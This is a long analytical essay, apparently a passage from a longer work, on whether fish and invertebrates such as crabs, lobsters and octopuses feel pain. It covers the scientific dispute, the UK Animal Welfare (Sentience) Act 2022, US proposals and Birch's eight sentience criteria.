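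### Replies from the other side

The most common reply is that the cortex argument excludes too much. In 2003, Sneddon complained that Rose had ignored research on birds and amphibians, which she thought showed that they feel pain without a neocortex, the layered cortex found in mammals. Dinets (2016) argued in *No cortex, no cry* that Key's reasoning would make crows, parrots and octopuses mindless machines. By the same logic, he wrote, crickets would be deaf because they lack humanlike ears, and fish could not move because they have no legs.

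The US Act covers parrots in zoos and the UK laws cover all birds, so protection under these laws does not depend on having a mammal's cortex. A defender of the cortex argument could consistently say that birds feel no pain either, but few lawmakers would agree.

Elwood (2016), in *A single strand of argument with unfounded conclusion*, used an analogy with eyesight, as Birch and colleagues later did, to argue that pain might have more than one mechanism. The analogy is a reason not to assume that the human mechanism is the only one, but it can't show that fish have another. We can test whether an animal sees by showing it something, but there's no equally direct test for whether it feels pain.

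Damasio and Damasio (2016) accepted that fish might not feel pain, but denied that pain in people depends exclusively on the cortex. If they are right, a fish's lack of a cortex is weaker evidence that it feels no pain than Key supposed. The rats that bit at syringes cannot settle the question either, because they support the argument only if removing the cortex makes an animal unconscious. Rose and colleagues wrote that scientists widely assume this, but someone who doubts that the cortex is necessary for pain has no reason to agree. People whose spinal cords have been severed are better evidence for the argument, because they can report that they feel nothing when a leg pulls away from a painful stimulus.

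Other replies concern brain activity in fish. Sneddon, Lopez-Luna and colleagues (2018), in *Fish sentience denial*, cited evidence that painful stimulation changes activity in the forebrain and midbrain in ways that harmless stimulation does not. A pure reflex need involve only the spinal cord and the lowest part of the brain. An earlier review, *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, described studies of trout and goldfish in which signals from a pinprick travelled as far as the forebrain. But signals from a soft brush also reached the forebrain, and the arrival of a signal there does not show that it produces a feeling.

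The goldfish experiments that Sneddon and colleagues described are harder to explain as reflex, because the fish weighed a threat against a need. They learned to avoid an area where they had received electric shocks, even though they had previously found food there. After three days, hunger began to outweigh the risk and they went back. Sceptics answer that unconscious processes could also do this weighing, and no behavioural experiment seems able to rule that out.

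### Where the dispute stands

Scientists have argued for over twenty years about whether fish feel pain, without agreeing on what evidence would settle the question. Sneddon and colleagues reported that even five-day-old zebrafish larvae become less active in acid, and that aspirin, morphine and lidocaine prevent this. Sceptics questioned the water chemistry and the drug doses. A critic could also object that researchers count different behaviours as signs of pain in different species, since trout did not swim less after acid. Sneddon has held since 2003 that signs of pain may vary between species, which is plausible but makes her hypothesis harder to refute.

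Neither side has moved much. Sneddon and colleagues published an article accusing their critics of denial. Diggles and Browman (2018) replied that the article added nothing substantive and that they had nothing to add either. Twenty researchers, including Rose and Key, then signed *Reasons to Be Skeptical about Sentience and Pain in Fishes* (Diggles, Arlinghaus and colleagues, 2023), which linked the field's scientific standards to global food security as well as animal welfare. In *Lack of neocortex does not imply fish cannot feel pain*, Striedter (2016) suspected that strong prior beliefs lead scientists to draw opposite conclusions from essentially the same data.

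The question remains unsettled in recent journalism. *The surprisingly profound debate over whether fish feel pain* (2025), an article on the site QOSHE, reported that evidence for fish pain had accumulated over 25 years while some prominent sceptics still doubted it. Donovan wrote in March 2026 that none of the research definitively proves that fish feel pain. The sceptics have shown that the trout experiments do not prove it, but their argument from the cortex does not rule it out.

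Researchers also disagree about how much this uncertainty should matter to lawmakers. Sneddon and colleagues favour a precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious harm to welfare. They would multiply the probability that fish are sentient by the very large number of fish affected. Key objects that the cost to industry would be too high. Dinets replies that Key names possible victims of fish welfare laws, such as subsistence fishing, without showing that any such law has harmed them.

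The dispute also cannot explain the timing of the laws. Britain protected fish in laboratories more than a century before the trout experiments. According to *Debating Fish Pain*, by Arlinghaus, Cooke and colleagues, the assumption that fish feel pain led to court cases and fishing legislation in Germany from the 1980s onward. Two decades of evidence since 2003 have not changed the US Act.

### Silent animals and a large industry

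Fish may have been neglected because people find them hard to sympathise with. Sneddon (2011), in *Pain Perception in Fish*, listed three obstacles to judging whether a fish is in pain: its evolutionary distance from us, its lack of an audible cry and its apparently expressionless appearance. The QOSHE article noted that fish do make many sounds, but people generally can't hear them. Sneddon and colleagues cited people's stronger emotional attachment to other mammals as one reason fish lack the protection given to mammals.

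These explanations are plausible, and they fit the idea that the law is influenced by how similar animals seem to us. However, English law protects a pet goldfish from its owner but exempts the crew that catches a cod, even though a goldfish's face is no more expressive than a cod's. Lawmakers seem to have based protection on what people were doing with the fish.

Comparing farmed fish with farmed mammals is a better test of whether the law favors animals more like us, because both belong to large food industries. The English farming regulations cover pigs but not salmon. Cost alone does not explain this, since pig farmers also have to pay for better welfare. Pigs' greater likeness to us may be part of the reason, but lawmakers also knew less about what salmon need, and farmers keep fish in far larger groups.

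American slaughter law suggests that animals are much less likely to be protected when people kill them in very large numbers. The Humane Methods of Slaughter Act, passed in 1958, names cattle, horses, sheep and pigs among the animals that slaughterhouses must treat humanely. The Department of Agriculture does not apply it to chickens, which Americans eat by the billions each year. Chickens have faces, cry out audibly and are closer relatives of ours than fish are, but these traits have not been enough to bring them under the law.

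The numbers are larger still for fish. The QOSHE article estimates that fishing and fish farming kill hundreds of billions of them every year. Brown (2016), in *Fish pain*, expected that changing how commercial fisheries catch and kill fish would be very expensive. Welfare laws are also hard to apply to wild-caught animals, because they usually place duties on an animal's keeper or on premises that an inspector can visit. Nobody keeps a wild cod, and a trawler can haul in thousands of fish at once, far from shore. Many die before anyone handles them.

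The German cases fit this pattern, since the first targets were fishing competitions, and giving those up is much cheaper than redesigning a fishing fleet. Courts held the competitions to be unjustifiable because their main purpose was to compete. Anglers have still resisted the idea that fish feel pain. Donovan recounts that in the 1960s the South African scientist J.L.B. Smith, himself an angler, attributed interest in the subject to hostility toward anglers.

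### Everything without a backbone

Lawmakers treated invertebrates as a single class partly because of how they defined the word. The UK 2006 Act defines an invertebrate as any animal that is not a vertebrate. This category covers the great majority of animal species, including octopuses, wasps, jellyfish and sponges, and its members share only the lack of a backbone. It does not follow descent either, since a starfish is more closely related to a human than to an octopus.

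Treating invertebrates as a single class was convenient. A duty to protect all of them from suffering would have raised questions about farmers who spray crops and householders who put down slug pellets. Scientists also had little evidence to distinguish the groups that might suffer from those that almost certainly don't. Excluding them all spared Parliament from deciding which ones to protect, but it also meant that new evidence about octopuses made no difference to their legal protection while they were in the same category as sponges.

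Lawmakers could include invertebrates when they had a different aim. The Zoo Licensing Act 1981, which was written to license zoos, covers insects and every other multicellular organism that is not a plant or a fungus, according to the Animal Sentience Committee. Including insects would burden few zoos. The UK 2006 Act also allows ministers to add invertebrates "of any description", so Parliament expected that the law might eventually need to protect some invertebrates but not others. Other UK laws have since made that distinction, and the committee says that the discussion is now moving on to some insects and arachnids.

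### Proposals in the United States

In the United States, the Public Health Service policy on research animals covers only live vertebrates, so it gives some protection to a zebrafish in a funded laboratory but none to an octopus. In September 2023 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) asked for public comments on proposed guidance for the care and use of octopuses and other cephalopods at institutions that follow the policy. Like the policy, such guidance would apply only to institutions that receive the funding.

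A bill in Congress would go further. Representative Betty McCollum, a Minnesota Democrat, introduced the *Cold-blooded Animal Research and Exhibition Act* (H.R. 2976) on April 21, 2025. It would extend the US Act's definition of "animal" to any cold-blooded animal, "including a reptile, amphibian, cephalopod, or fish". Taken literally, "cold-blooded animal" might cover crabs and insects too, because "including" introduces examples, not a complete list.

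The bill is meant to widen the US Act, but it keeps the main exclusions and would change little for the largest users of excluded animals. Birds, rats and mice bred for research would stay outside the Act, as would fish used for food or in research on fish farming. The Act would cover a zebrafish bred for medical experiments but not a mouse bred for the same laboratory, although the mouse is a far closer relative of ours and has the cortex that Rose and Key consider necessary for pain.

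Smaller businesses have opposed H.R. 2976. USARK, a trade group for reptile keepers, warned its members in *Federal Herp and Fish Regulations* (2025) that breeders and other businesses would need federal licences and inspections. McCollum had introduced an earlier version near the end of the previous Congress, which adjourned without passing it. The current bill went to the House Committee on Agriculture the day she introduced it, and in July 2026 LegiScan still showed no further action, amendments or other sponsors. It will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

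## Why did the UK add crabs, lobsters and octopuses in 2022?

The bill that became the UK 2022 Act covered only vertebrates when ministers introduced it to Parliament. In November 2021, they published a scientific review of whether cephalopods, such as octopuses, and decapods, such as crabs and lobsters, can feel, and proposed adding both groups the same day. The law doesn't seem to have simply followed the science, despite the timing. Octopuses already had some protection in British laboratories, and ministers have been much slower to apply the review's conclusions to the laws that govern how people treat crabs and lobsters.

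### From one octopus to all cephalopods

In 1993, the common octopus, *Octopus vulgaris*, became the first and, at the time, only invertebrate protected under the UK 1986 Act. Scientists then needed a licence to perform a painful procedure on a common octopus, but not on a squid or another kind of octopus. The government probably chose the common octopus because researchers knew that species best.

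In 2010 the European Union adopted a directive on animals used in science that covered all live cephalopods. The UK, then still a member, changed the 1986 Act to match in 2012, but neither change protected decapods.

Ministers could already protect invertebrates outside laboratories by adding them to the UK 2006 Act, but they have never done so for decapods. While Michael Gove was environment secretary, a group of vets, animal welfare experts and celebrities wrote to ask him to add them. MRCVSonline, a veterinary news site, reported that the British Veterinary Association had signed the letter and that a petition had gathered more than 22,000 signatures. The site also stated that food processors, supermarkets and restaurants had no legal duty to consider the welfare of crabs and lobsters, though campaigners later argued that they did.

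### A clause lost to Brexit

The campaign also targeted a bill on animal sentience, which existed because of Brexit. Article 13 of the EU's main working treaty describes animals as sentient beings. It requires the EU and its member states to pay full regard to their welfare when making policy in six areas, including agriculture, fisheries, transport and research. It also requires them to respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage.

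When Parliament debated the law for leaving the EU, several members proposed amendments to carry Article 13 into UK law. The government refused, according to Defra's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), and said it would consider how to recognise sentience more widely. Louise Haigh, a Labour MP who supported one of the amendments, gave a less favourable account in *Decapod crustaceans* (2019), saying that the government defeated the amendment and published a draft bill instead.

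The draft appeared in December 2017 and covered both animal sentience and sentencing for animal cruelty. A House of Commons committee recommended a separate law on sentience. A minister later acknowledged that the committee had also pointed out legal risks in the draft. He was concerned about judicial review, in which a court decides whether a public body has acted lawfully. A firmer duty on ministers to consider animals might make it easier for a campaign group to take them to court.

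By 2019 the main parties were competing on animal welfare. Labour consulted on a plan to widen the legal definition of "animal" to include decapods and cephalopods, as Norway, Switzerland and New Zealand had done. The Conservatives promised new laws on animal sentience in their manifesto and won the election.

Brexit explains why a sentience bill came before Parliament, but not why it ended up covering crabs. Article 13, the clause lost through Brexit, does not mention crabs, so the government could have replaced it without including them. The bill it introduced in May 2021 covered only vertebrates.

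### A review that arrived late

In 2020 Defra commissioned the consultancy arm of the London School of Economics to review the evidence on decapods and cephalopods. Defra's notes give "ongoing discussion" about these animals as the reason, while Business News Wales attributed the review to pressure from campaigners. Jonathan Birch led the review, which was still unpublished when the bill reached the House of Lords.

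Lord Benyon, the Defra minister in charge of the bill, opened the first main debate on 16 June 2021. He told peers that the evidence of sentience in vertebrates was clear, and that ministers could add invertebrates later if the evidence for them became clear. Parallel Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill [HL]* (2021) reproduces his speeches from Hansard, the official record of debates.

Several peers did not want to wait. In a debate reproduced on Parallel Parliament, Baroness Hayman of Ullock, speaking for Labour, said that there was already ample evidence and that the Scottish Animal Welfare Commission, which advises the Scottish Government, had accepted the wider definition. Baroness Jones of Moulsecoomb, a Green, and Baroness Fookes, a Conservative, proposed adding "any cephalopod or decapod" (UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill [HL]*).

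Campaigners suspected that Defra was holding the review back. In the UK Journal of Animal Law's *Action Plan for Animal Welfare Special* (August 2021), they complained that the London School of Economics had finished the work in 2020 and that the welfare problems were too severe to justify delay. According to Defra's notes, publication followed peer review, which might account for some of the time.

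Defra published the review on 19 November 2021. The government's amendment to add cephalopods and decapods has the same date in UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill [HL]* (2021), so ministers must have decided to add them before the public saw the evidence.

Lord Goldsmith, the animal welfare minister, announced that "the science is now clear that decapods and cephalopods can feel pain". This was firmer than the review, which had found strong evidence of sentience but had not claimed proof. In the same announcement, the government assured the fishing and restaurant industries that nothing would change for them. The animal rights group Surge quoted him in its headline, *UK declares shellfish sentient but with "no direct impact" on industry*, and complained that marine animals would get no new protection soon.

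### The argument in the Lords

Most of the opposition in the House of Lords was to the committee that the bill would create. Opponents generally accepted that animals are sentient and called the bill unnecessary, according to The Conversation's *Animal sentience bill is necessary for the UK*. They feared what an official committee might say about activities they valued, and Benyon answered them one by one:

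- Lord Forsyth was worried about fishing. Benyon said that if the committee criticised how trawlers work, a minister would still have to consider wider matters, such as the public's supply of healthy fish.
- Baroness Deech and Lord Moylan were worried about medical research. Benyon said that the government had no plans to change how it regulated animal experiments, and agreed that they had helped to produce the Covid vaccine.
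- Lord Howard of Rising was worried about judicial review. Benyon conceded that someone might be able to challenge a poor government reply in court, but thought that the grounds for such a case would exist whether or not the committee had reported.

Moylan also had a philosophical objection. In a speech that Parallel Parliament reproduces, he predicted "footling arguments" about whether ganglions are the same as brains. (Ganglions are clusters of nerve cells that process much of the information in many invertebrates' nervous systems.) He thought the bill would replace people's moral obligations to animals with litigation. This is a serious worry about such laws, but it applies to dogs as much as to crabs, so it gives no reason to include one in the bill and leave out the other.

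The amendment came up on 6 December, sponsored jointly by Benyon, Labour's Hayman and the Liberal Democrat Baroness Bakewell. Swansea Bay News' *Crabs and lobsters unite the parties and move one step closer* reported that peers agreed to it after a late-night debate, and that such joint sponsorship was thought to have happened only once before in recent history.

Benyon defended the science that evening in a debate reproduced by Parallel Parliament, saying that the reviewers had studied some 300 pieces of work. The Earl of Caithness asked whether science would be the "absolute arbiter" for the new committee, a phrase Benyon had used about pollinating insects a few months earlier. Benyon said yes, but added that scientists can give conflicting advice and that ministers must choose their experts with care.

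A week later, at the bill's last stage in the Lords, Lord Herbert made the best-known attack on the amendment. He chairs the Countryside Alliance, which campaigns for hunting, shooting and other rural pursuits. He said that, with thousands dead in a pandemic, Parliament was making sure that no policy could "hurt the feelings of a prawn" (Herbert, 2021, *Nick warns of "serious deficiencies" in the Animal Sentience Bill*). His joke depends on the listener finding a prawn too unlike a person to have feelings that matter. He made a better point in the same speech when he said that the bill did not define sentience.

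### What the Act does

The bill became law on 28 April 2022. It creates no offence, so a cook who boils a crab alive does not break the UK 2022 Act. The Act also does not directly state that crabs are sentient. Defra's notes explain that it recognises sentience indirectly, by directing the committee to report on the welfare of "animals as sentient beings" and then listing the animals this covers.

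The committee chooses which policies to examine. Benyon expected it to have eight to twelve members and to produce six to eight reports a year. Its remit is wider than Article 13's six policy areas, because it can look at any department's policies, including those on wild animals. But it can't look at matters that Parliament has devolved to Scotland, Wales or Northern Ireland, which include animal welfare. Its recommendations must respect religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage, a condition that Article 13 set in almost the same wording.

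If ministers wrote new rules on crab fishing, the committee could report that ministers had ignored how long crabs suffer out of water. Ministers would have three months, not counting parliamentary breaks, to reply. They could answer that they had considered the crabs and decided that fishermen's livelihoods mattered more, and the Act would require nothing further.

Some MPs wanted to add a clause requiring the government to write a sentience strategy and report on it every year (Vaz, 2022, *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill, Report Stage and Third Reading*). MPs rejected the clause in March 2022 by 286 votes to 179.

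The Secretary of State can add another kind of invertebrate to the Act by regulations if he or she considers it sentient and both Houses approve. The test in the UK 2006 Act is so similar that a minister who believed Goldsmith's statement about crabs would have had grounds to use either power.

### Conflicting definitions

The 2022 Act covers decapods, but the UK 1986 Act still does not. As a result, according to the Animal Sentience Committee's January 2026 paper on the definition of "animal", a scientist can carry out a painful procedure on a lobster without a licence or an ethical review. There are also no official codes for housing or killing laboratory decapods.

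The committee recommended that other laws adopt the definition in the UK 2022 Act by referring to it. Adding a new group to that Act would then extend all of those laws to the group at once. The committee also wanted the UK 2006 Act to state explicitly that animals are sentient.

| Law | Does it cover octopuses and squid? | Does it cover crabs and lobsters? | Additions the committee recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
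| UK 2022 Act | Yes | Yes | None |
| UK 2006 Act | No | No | Cephalopods and decapods |
| UK 1986 Act | Yes | No | Decapods |
| Farmed animals regulations 2007 | No | No | Cephalopods, decapods, fish, reptiles and amphibians |
| Veterinary Surgeons Act 1966 | No | No | Cephalopods, decapods, fish and amphibians |
| Time of killing regulations 2015 | Yes, by a general duty | Yes, by a general duty | None |

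The committee at first misread the rule in the last row. In the version that its chair sent to MPs in February, Meredith and Hawkins wrote that the regulations on killing did not include cephalopods and decapods. The version updated in April says that the regulations do refer to invertebrates, but that nobody has explained what they require. Cooks and fishmongers probably knew little about the rule, given that the government's own advisers had misread it.

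The Animal Sentience Committee's web page lists government responses to formal reports on subjects including online safety and rented housing, but lists the paper on definitions under correspondence.

In March 2026, the Home Office, which is responsible for the UK 1986 Act, wrote to a different advisory body, the Animals in Science Committee, about one of the gaps. The letter, *Regulation of decapods* (Reynolds, 2026), set out a plan in phases. Laboratories would first adopt welfare standards written by their own industry, with voluntary reporting and some training. Officials would then fill gaps in the guidance and perhaps commission technical advice. Ministers would only then consider making decapods protected animals. Reynolds gave no dates, though he promised a plan with milestones.

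He did, however, say that the work started from the recognition of decapods in the UK's 2022 Act. Officials had also needed to know how much research on decapods takes place in Britain, and the British Pharmacological Society's *Call for evidence on the use of decapod crustaceans* publicised an exercise to find out.

### Lobsters in the kitchen

The shellfish industry began to prepare for new rules before the UK 2022 Act had passed. In March 2022 its trade body, the Shellfish Association of Great Britain (SAGB), announced a project to write guidance on handling and killing crabs and lobsters. SAGB's *Developing best practice guidance on crustacea handling and despatch* (2022) says businesses already looked after these animals because live ones in good condition fetch the best price. Price does give businesses a reason to look after the animals until they are sold, but it gives a cook no reason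 to kill a lobster quickly. The industry's *Codes of Practice for the Welfare of Crabs, Lobsters, Crawfish and Nephrops* (2024) encourage firms to put a senior manager in charge of welfare. (Nephrops are the small lobsters that people eat as langoustines or scampi.)

The Animal Law Foundation, a charity, thought the law already required more. The regulations on killing, from 2014 in Wales and 2015 in England, forbid causing an animal avoidable pain, distress or suffering while killing it, and this part of the rules covers invertebrates. The person doing the killing must also have the skill to do it humanely.

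The foundation argues that boiling lobsters is already an offence because quicker methods make the suffering it causes avoidable. Parliament accepted in 2022 that lobsters can suffer. Boiling takes minutes to kill a lobster, while a competent cook can kill one in no more than ten seconds by cutting it in half lengthwise. Cooks can also kill crabs with two quick spikes, and some kitchens have electrical stunning devices. UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) summarises the case the foundation put to the Welsh Government.

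The first step used to be the weakest, because before 2022 a restaurant could have replied that nobody had shown that lobsters feel pain, so there was no suffering to avoid. That reply would now contradict the government's own position. Ministers had promised the restaurant trade that recognising decapods would have no direct impact on it, which was true in the narrow sense that the UK 2022 Act changed no other law. But the Act strengthened the case that an older law forbids what many kitchens do.

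The foundation took the argument to Defra and made clear that it would sue if necessary, according to Restaurant Online's *Live boiling of crustaceans ruled incompatible with welfare law* (2025). In December 2025 the government promised, in its Animal Welfare Strategy for England, to publish guidance on which methods of killing decapods comply with the existing rules, and to make clear in it that live boiling is not acceptable. SAGB (2026), writing for the industry, also accepted that the regulations seem to apply to decapods and complained only that the government had never explained how.

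Newspapers reported the strategy as a ban, as in The Independent's *Boiling live lobsters to be banned in animal rights reforms*. The Staff Canteen's *UK government maintains plan to end boiling of live crustaceans*, written for chefs, more accurately described it as existing policy, not a change in the law. Asked in March 2026 when the guidance would appear, the Defra minister Angela Eagle said it was under development and gave no date (Parallel Parliament, *Cephalopods and Shellfish*, 2026).

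Wales has reached about the same point. After the foundation and 42 other organisations and legal experts wrote to the Welsh Government, it replied that boiling animals alive is not an acceptable method of slaughter (Neve, *Welsh Government considers legislation to prevent lobsters being boiled alive*). It also said that the Animal Welfare Committee, which advises the governments in London, Cardiff and Edinburgh, would review how people catch, land and handle decapods.

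Mike Hedges, a member of the Welsh Parliament, welcomed the reply but objected to the wait. In *The Welsh Government says boiling lobsters alive is wrong*, he argued that a broad review should not delay action on one method of killing when the science and the law were already clear. He wrote that Welsh restaurants were still dropping conscious lobsters into boiling water.

### What moved the line?

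Evidence seems to best explain which invertebrates Parliament added. Ministers refused to include decapods in June 2021, when many peers and the British Veterinary Association already wanted them to. They changed their minds after receiving the review, and added exactly the two groups it covered. Nothing else changed so abruptly that autumn. Relatedness to humans can't explain the choice, because Parliament left out snails, which are as closely related to us as octopuses are.

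A sceptic might answer that the review gave ministers an excuse to do what Parliament was going to make them do anyway. The opposition parties were already asking for the change, and UK Parliament's *Lords discuss key areas of Animal Welfare (Sentience) Bill* attributes the amendment to calls from members across the House. It is hard to know what would have happened if Birch and his colleagues had found little evidence of sentience. Benyon could have used the review to refuse the amendment, though some peers would surely have kept pushing for it.

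Evidence explains much less about which law ministers changed. Adding decapods to the UK 2006 Act would have given anyone who keeps a live lobster, from a fishmonger to an aquarium, a duty of care backed by criminal penalties. Ministers instead chose a law that costs the fishing industry nothing. They have moved more slowly where recognition would be expensive or awkward, with voluntary standards for laboratories and a promise of guidance for kitchens. Crustacean Compassion is still campaigning in 2026, through *Protect The 'Pods*, for ministers to amend the UK 2006 Act.

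The difficulty of amending the UK 2006 Act to cover these animals doesn't fully explain why it hasn't been done, either. Officials would have to decide how a duty of care applies to crabs in a fisherman's pot or prawns in a tank, and they know less about what these animals need than about what dogs need. But four years have passed since the UK 2022 Act became law, which is long enough to have started answering such questions.

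Public feeling probably mattered most at the beginning. Defra asked scientists about decapods and cephalopods because people had been campaigning for them, which few people do for snails. Sympathy for lobsters seems to be widespread. Restaurant Online cited a YouGov poll in which almost 80 percent of the British public thought it unacceptable to boil decapods alive if they experience pain. Because the question was conditional, the poll shows that people would care about a lobster's pain, but not whether they believe lobsters feel it. Many may have been waiting for scientists to answer that, as ministers said they themselves were.

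If campaigners decide which animals scientists assess, an animal that nobody campaigns for could go without legal protection however much it suffers. The Animal Sentience Committee has recommended a clear process for reviewing evidence of sentience.

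## Does a scientific test for sentience measure likeness to humans?

Defra asked Birch's team about only two groups of invertebrates, but scientists can apply the team's test to any animal. The team set out eight criteria, judged how confident they were that a group of animals met each one, and turned the number met into a grade. None of the criteria mentions a face, a voice or a recent common ancestor. But the team adapted them from an older list designed for vertebrates, so the test may still favour animals that resemble us.

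### The eight criteria

Four of the criteria concern the nervous system and four concern behaviour. The review cites at least one experiment for each.

1. The animal has nociceptors. A severed octopus arm pulls away from a pinch or from acid, but not from a gentle touch or from seawater.
2. Its brain has regions that combine information from different senses. Octopuses finding their way through a maze can use what an arm feels together with what their eyes see.
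3. Nerves connect the nociceptors to those regions. The biologist Robyn Crook injected acid into octopuses' arms and recorded prolonged activity in the nerves leading to the brain, which a local anaesthetic silenced.
4. Drugs, or the animal's own brain chemicals, change its response to harm in a way that fits with easing pain or distress. Crayfish stressed by electric fields avoided the lit arms of a maze, but explored them again after receiving a drug that treats anxiety in people.
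5. The animal weighs harm against reward. Hermit crabs, which live in the empty shells of other animals, put up with stronger electric shocks before leaving a good shell than before leaving a poor one.
6. It protects the injured part of its body in a flexible way. Octopuses with a crushed arm held the wound in their beaks for at least ten minutes, and some later wrapped their other arms around it.
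7. It learns to associate harm with something neutral, or learns new ways to avoid harm. After researchers coated cuttlefish's favourite prey in bitter quinine, 26 of 32 avoided that prey in a later test. Among cuttlefish that had eaten it uncoated, 26 of 34 attacked it.
8. It values a painkiller when injured. Crook confined octopuses to their favourite chamber after an acid injection, then gave them an anaesthetic in a different one. They came to avoid the first chamber and prefer the second, while octopuses injected with salt water did not change their preference.

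The reviewers did not treat any of these as proof or consider them equally important. They considered valuing a painkiller especially compelling evidence, and having nociceptors weaker evidence, because an animal that feels nothing could easily have them. Their high confidence that octopuses value painkillers rests on a single study, in which eight animals received acid and then an anaesthetic.

The hermit crab experiment is weaker evidence than it sounds. The crabs left good shells at 17.7 volts on average and poor ones at 15.0, a difference that was barely significant under a lenient statistical test and would not have been under the more usual one. The shells also differed in shape, so the wires may have pressed more closely against crabs in the poor ones. In a later experiment, crabs were more likely to stay in a shell despite shocks if they could smell a predator. But a strong smell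 of mussels, which they eat, had the same effect, which is hard to explain as fear of leaving the shell. The reviewers had only medium confidence that hermit crabs make such trade-offs.

### From criteria to grades

A criterion counts towards the grade only if the reviewers have "high" or "very high" confidence that the animal meets it. Very high confidence means the evidence leaves no room for reasonable doubt, and high confidence means the reviewers are convinced but some room for doubt remains. Confidence is medium when they have concerns about how reliable the evidence is, low when there is little evidence either way, and very low or none when the evidence is seriously inadequate or missing.

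Meeting seven or eight criteria counts as very strong evidence of sentience, five or six as strong evidence, three or four as substantial evidence and two as some evidence. If an animal meets one or none, its sentience is unknown, or unlikely if good studies have shown that it fails the other criteria. The table applies this rule to the reviewers' confidence levels.

| Group | Criteria that count | Grade under the rule |
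|---|---|---|
| Octopuses | 7 | Very strong |
| True crabs, such as shore crabs and edible crabs | 5 | Strong |
| Cuttlefish | 4 | Substantial |
| Squid | 4 | Substantial |
| Hermit crabs and their relatives | 3 | Substantial |
| Clawed lobsters and crayfish | 3 | Substantial |
| Spiny lobsters | 2 | Some |
| Caridean shrimps, which include many common prawns | 2 | Some |
| Penaeid shrimps, which include king prawns | 1 | Unknown |
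| Nautiluses | 1 | Unknown |

In the text, the reviewers describe the evidence for caridean shrimps as substantial, which does not follow their own rule. They call the scheme a rule of thumb but do not explain this exception.

### How crabs earned their grade

The reviewers found no recordings from the nociceptors of true crabs. They were still highly confident that crabs have nociceptors, partly because insects do and partly because crabs have a version of a gene called *painless*. Fruit flies no longer avoid harmful heat when scientists disable that gene.

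The evidence about the brain was better. In one experiment, crabs gradually stopped trying to escape from a repeated visual threat. When the experimenters changed the background, the crabs reacted again, and so did a brain region that helps combine information and form memories.

The evidence on drugs is more mixed. A team in Buenos Aires found that morphine made crabs respond less to electric shocks, and that a drug which blocks morphine cancelled the effect. But morphine left crabs of a different species limp, so it may simply make some crabs sluggish. The reviewers nonetheless had very high confidence that crabs meet this criterion, which requires only that a drug's effects be consistent with relieving pain or distress. *Humane Slaughter of Edible Decapod Crustaceans* points out that such evidence does not prove pain, and that proof is not possible for any animal. The reviewers could therefore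 be very confident that crabs meet the criterion without being as confident that crabs feel pain.

In behavioural tests, crabs injected with an irritant in one claw rubbed it with the other claw and put less weight on it. Crabs shocked in a lit chamber were slower to enter it the next day than crabs given the same shocks in a dark one, which suggests they had learned where the danger was. In a later test with shore crabs, 36 of 66 chose a shelter where they had been safe over one where they had received shocks, little better than chance. The reviewers thought this task was harder and gave the result less weight.

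True crabs therefore meet five criteria. Researchers have not traced the nerves that would carry signals from a crab's nociceptors to the integrating parts of its brain, nor tested whether an injured crab will seek out a painkiller. They also have too little evidence to tell whether true crabs weigh harm against reward. If the reviewers had been slightly less confident about learning, the grade would have dropped from strong to substantial.

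### Why the review included every decapod

There are about 15,000 species of decapod, and scientists have studied very few of them for signs of sentience. Birch and colleagues recommended protecting them all, including the penaeid shrimps, for which they found very little evidence. They gave three main reasons:

- The differences in grade largely reflect which animals scientists chose to study, often because those animals were easy to keep or lived near the laboratory.
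- Lawmakers already generalise in this way for mammals. Much of the evidence of sentience in mammals comes from laboratory rats, but British law does not leave out mammals that nobody has studied.
- A law that protected one kind of shrimp but not another would be very confusing.

Swiss animal welfare rules cover decapods that mainly walk but not those that mainly swim. The reviewers objected to this alternative because it would exclude caridean shrimps, for which the evidence of sentience is as strong as for spiny lobsters.

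The recommendation therefore relies partly on descent, but on relatedness to crabs, not to humans. The argument for protecting king prawns is that they are related to animals for which there is good evidence of sentience.

### Likeness as a reason and likeness as evidence

Likeness to humans might matter in two ways. One person might think an octopus deserves protection because it is like us, for instance because it is curious and good at solving puzzles. Another might think it deserves protection because it can suffer, and that its likeness to us is only evidence that it can. If scientists discovered that octopuses solve puzzles without feeling anything, only the second person would have a reason to change their mind.

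Birch's team uses likeness in the second way. Animals can't report their feelings as people can, so scientists have to start from humans and look for similar signs in other animals. Other mammals share our neocortex, and birds have a structure with similar connections, organised in clusters instead of layers. Fish have no close equivalent, and invertebrates lack even the basic division of the vertebrate brain into forebrain, midbrain and hindbrain. When there are no similar parts to compare, the team looks for similar functions, such as combining information from several senses or weighing a danger against a reward.

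The older list, which a working party of the Institute of Medical Ethics published in 1991, was closer to a test of likeness to mammals. It looked for brain centres "analogous to the human cerebral cortex", for receptors that respond to opioids, and for reactions to injury that were "functionally similar to the human response". Birch's team dropped the emphasis on the cortex and allowed chemicals other than opioids to count. The team also made the behavioural criteria stricter, because a simple reflex could have satisfied the old ones.

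The new test therefore measures likeness to humans in how the nervous system works, rather than in looks or descent. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, more than any octopus does, but the US Act doesn't cover them.

### Does the test still favour mammals?

The reviewers argue that their criteria are reasonable because rats meet all of them, and rigorous because jellyfish would not convincingly meet any. This is a sensible check, but it assumes that rats feel pain and jellyfish probably don't. An animal that suffers in a way unfamiliar to us could still meet few of the criteria.

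Squid may be an example. After a squid injures an arm, it becomes more alert to threats for up to two days, but researchers have not seen it touch or guard the wound. It seems able to reach the wound, since squid with injured arms handled blindfolds that experimenters had placed near the injury. Damage to one fin also makes nerves on the other side of the body more active, so squid may respond to an injury with their whole body instead of tending one spot. If squid feel pain, they may not feel it in a particular place, and a criterion about tending wounds would miss it. The review's grade only partly allows for this. Squid still earn a grade of substantial evidence by meeting other criteria, but they get no credit for becoming more sensitive after an injury, because animals without brains can do that too.

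Little-studied animals also score low. The reviewers reply that low confidence means only that there is little evidence, not that the animal has failed a criterion. They never had high confidence that any group failed one. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* makes a similar point about a rival list of 17 criteria. Decapods meet 14 of them, and nobody has tested them on the other three.

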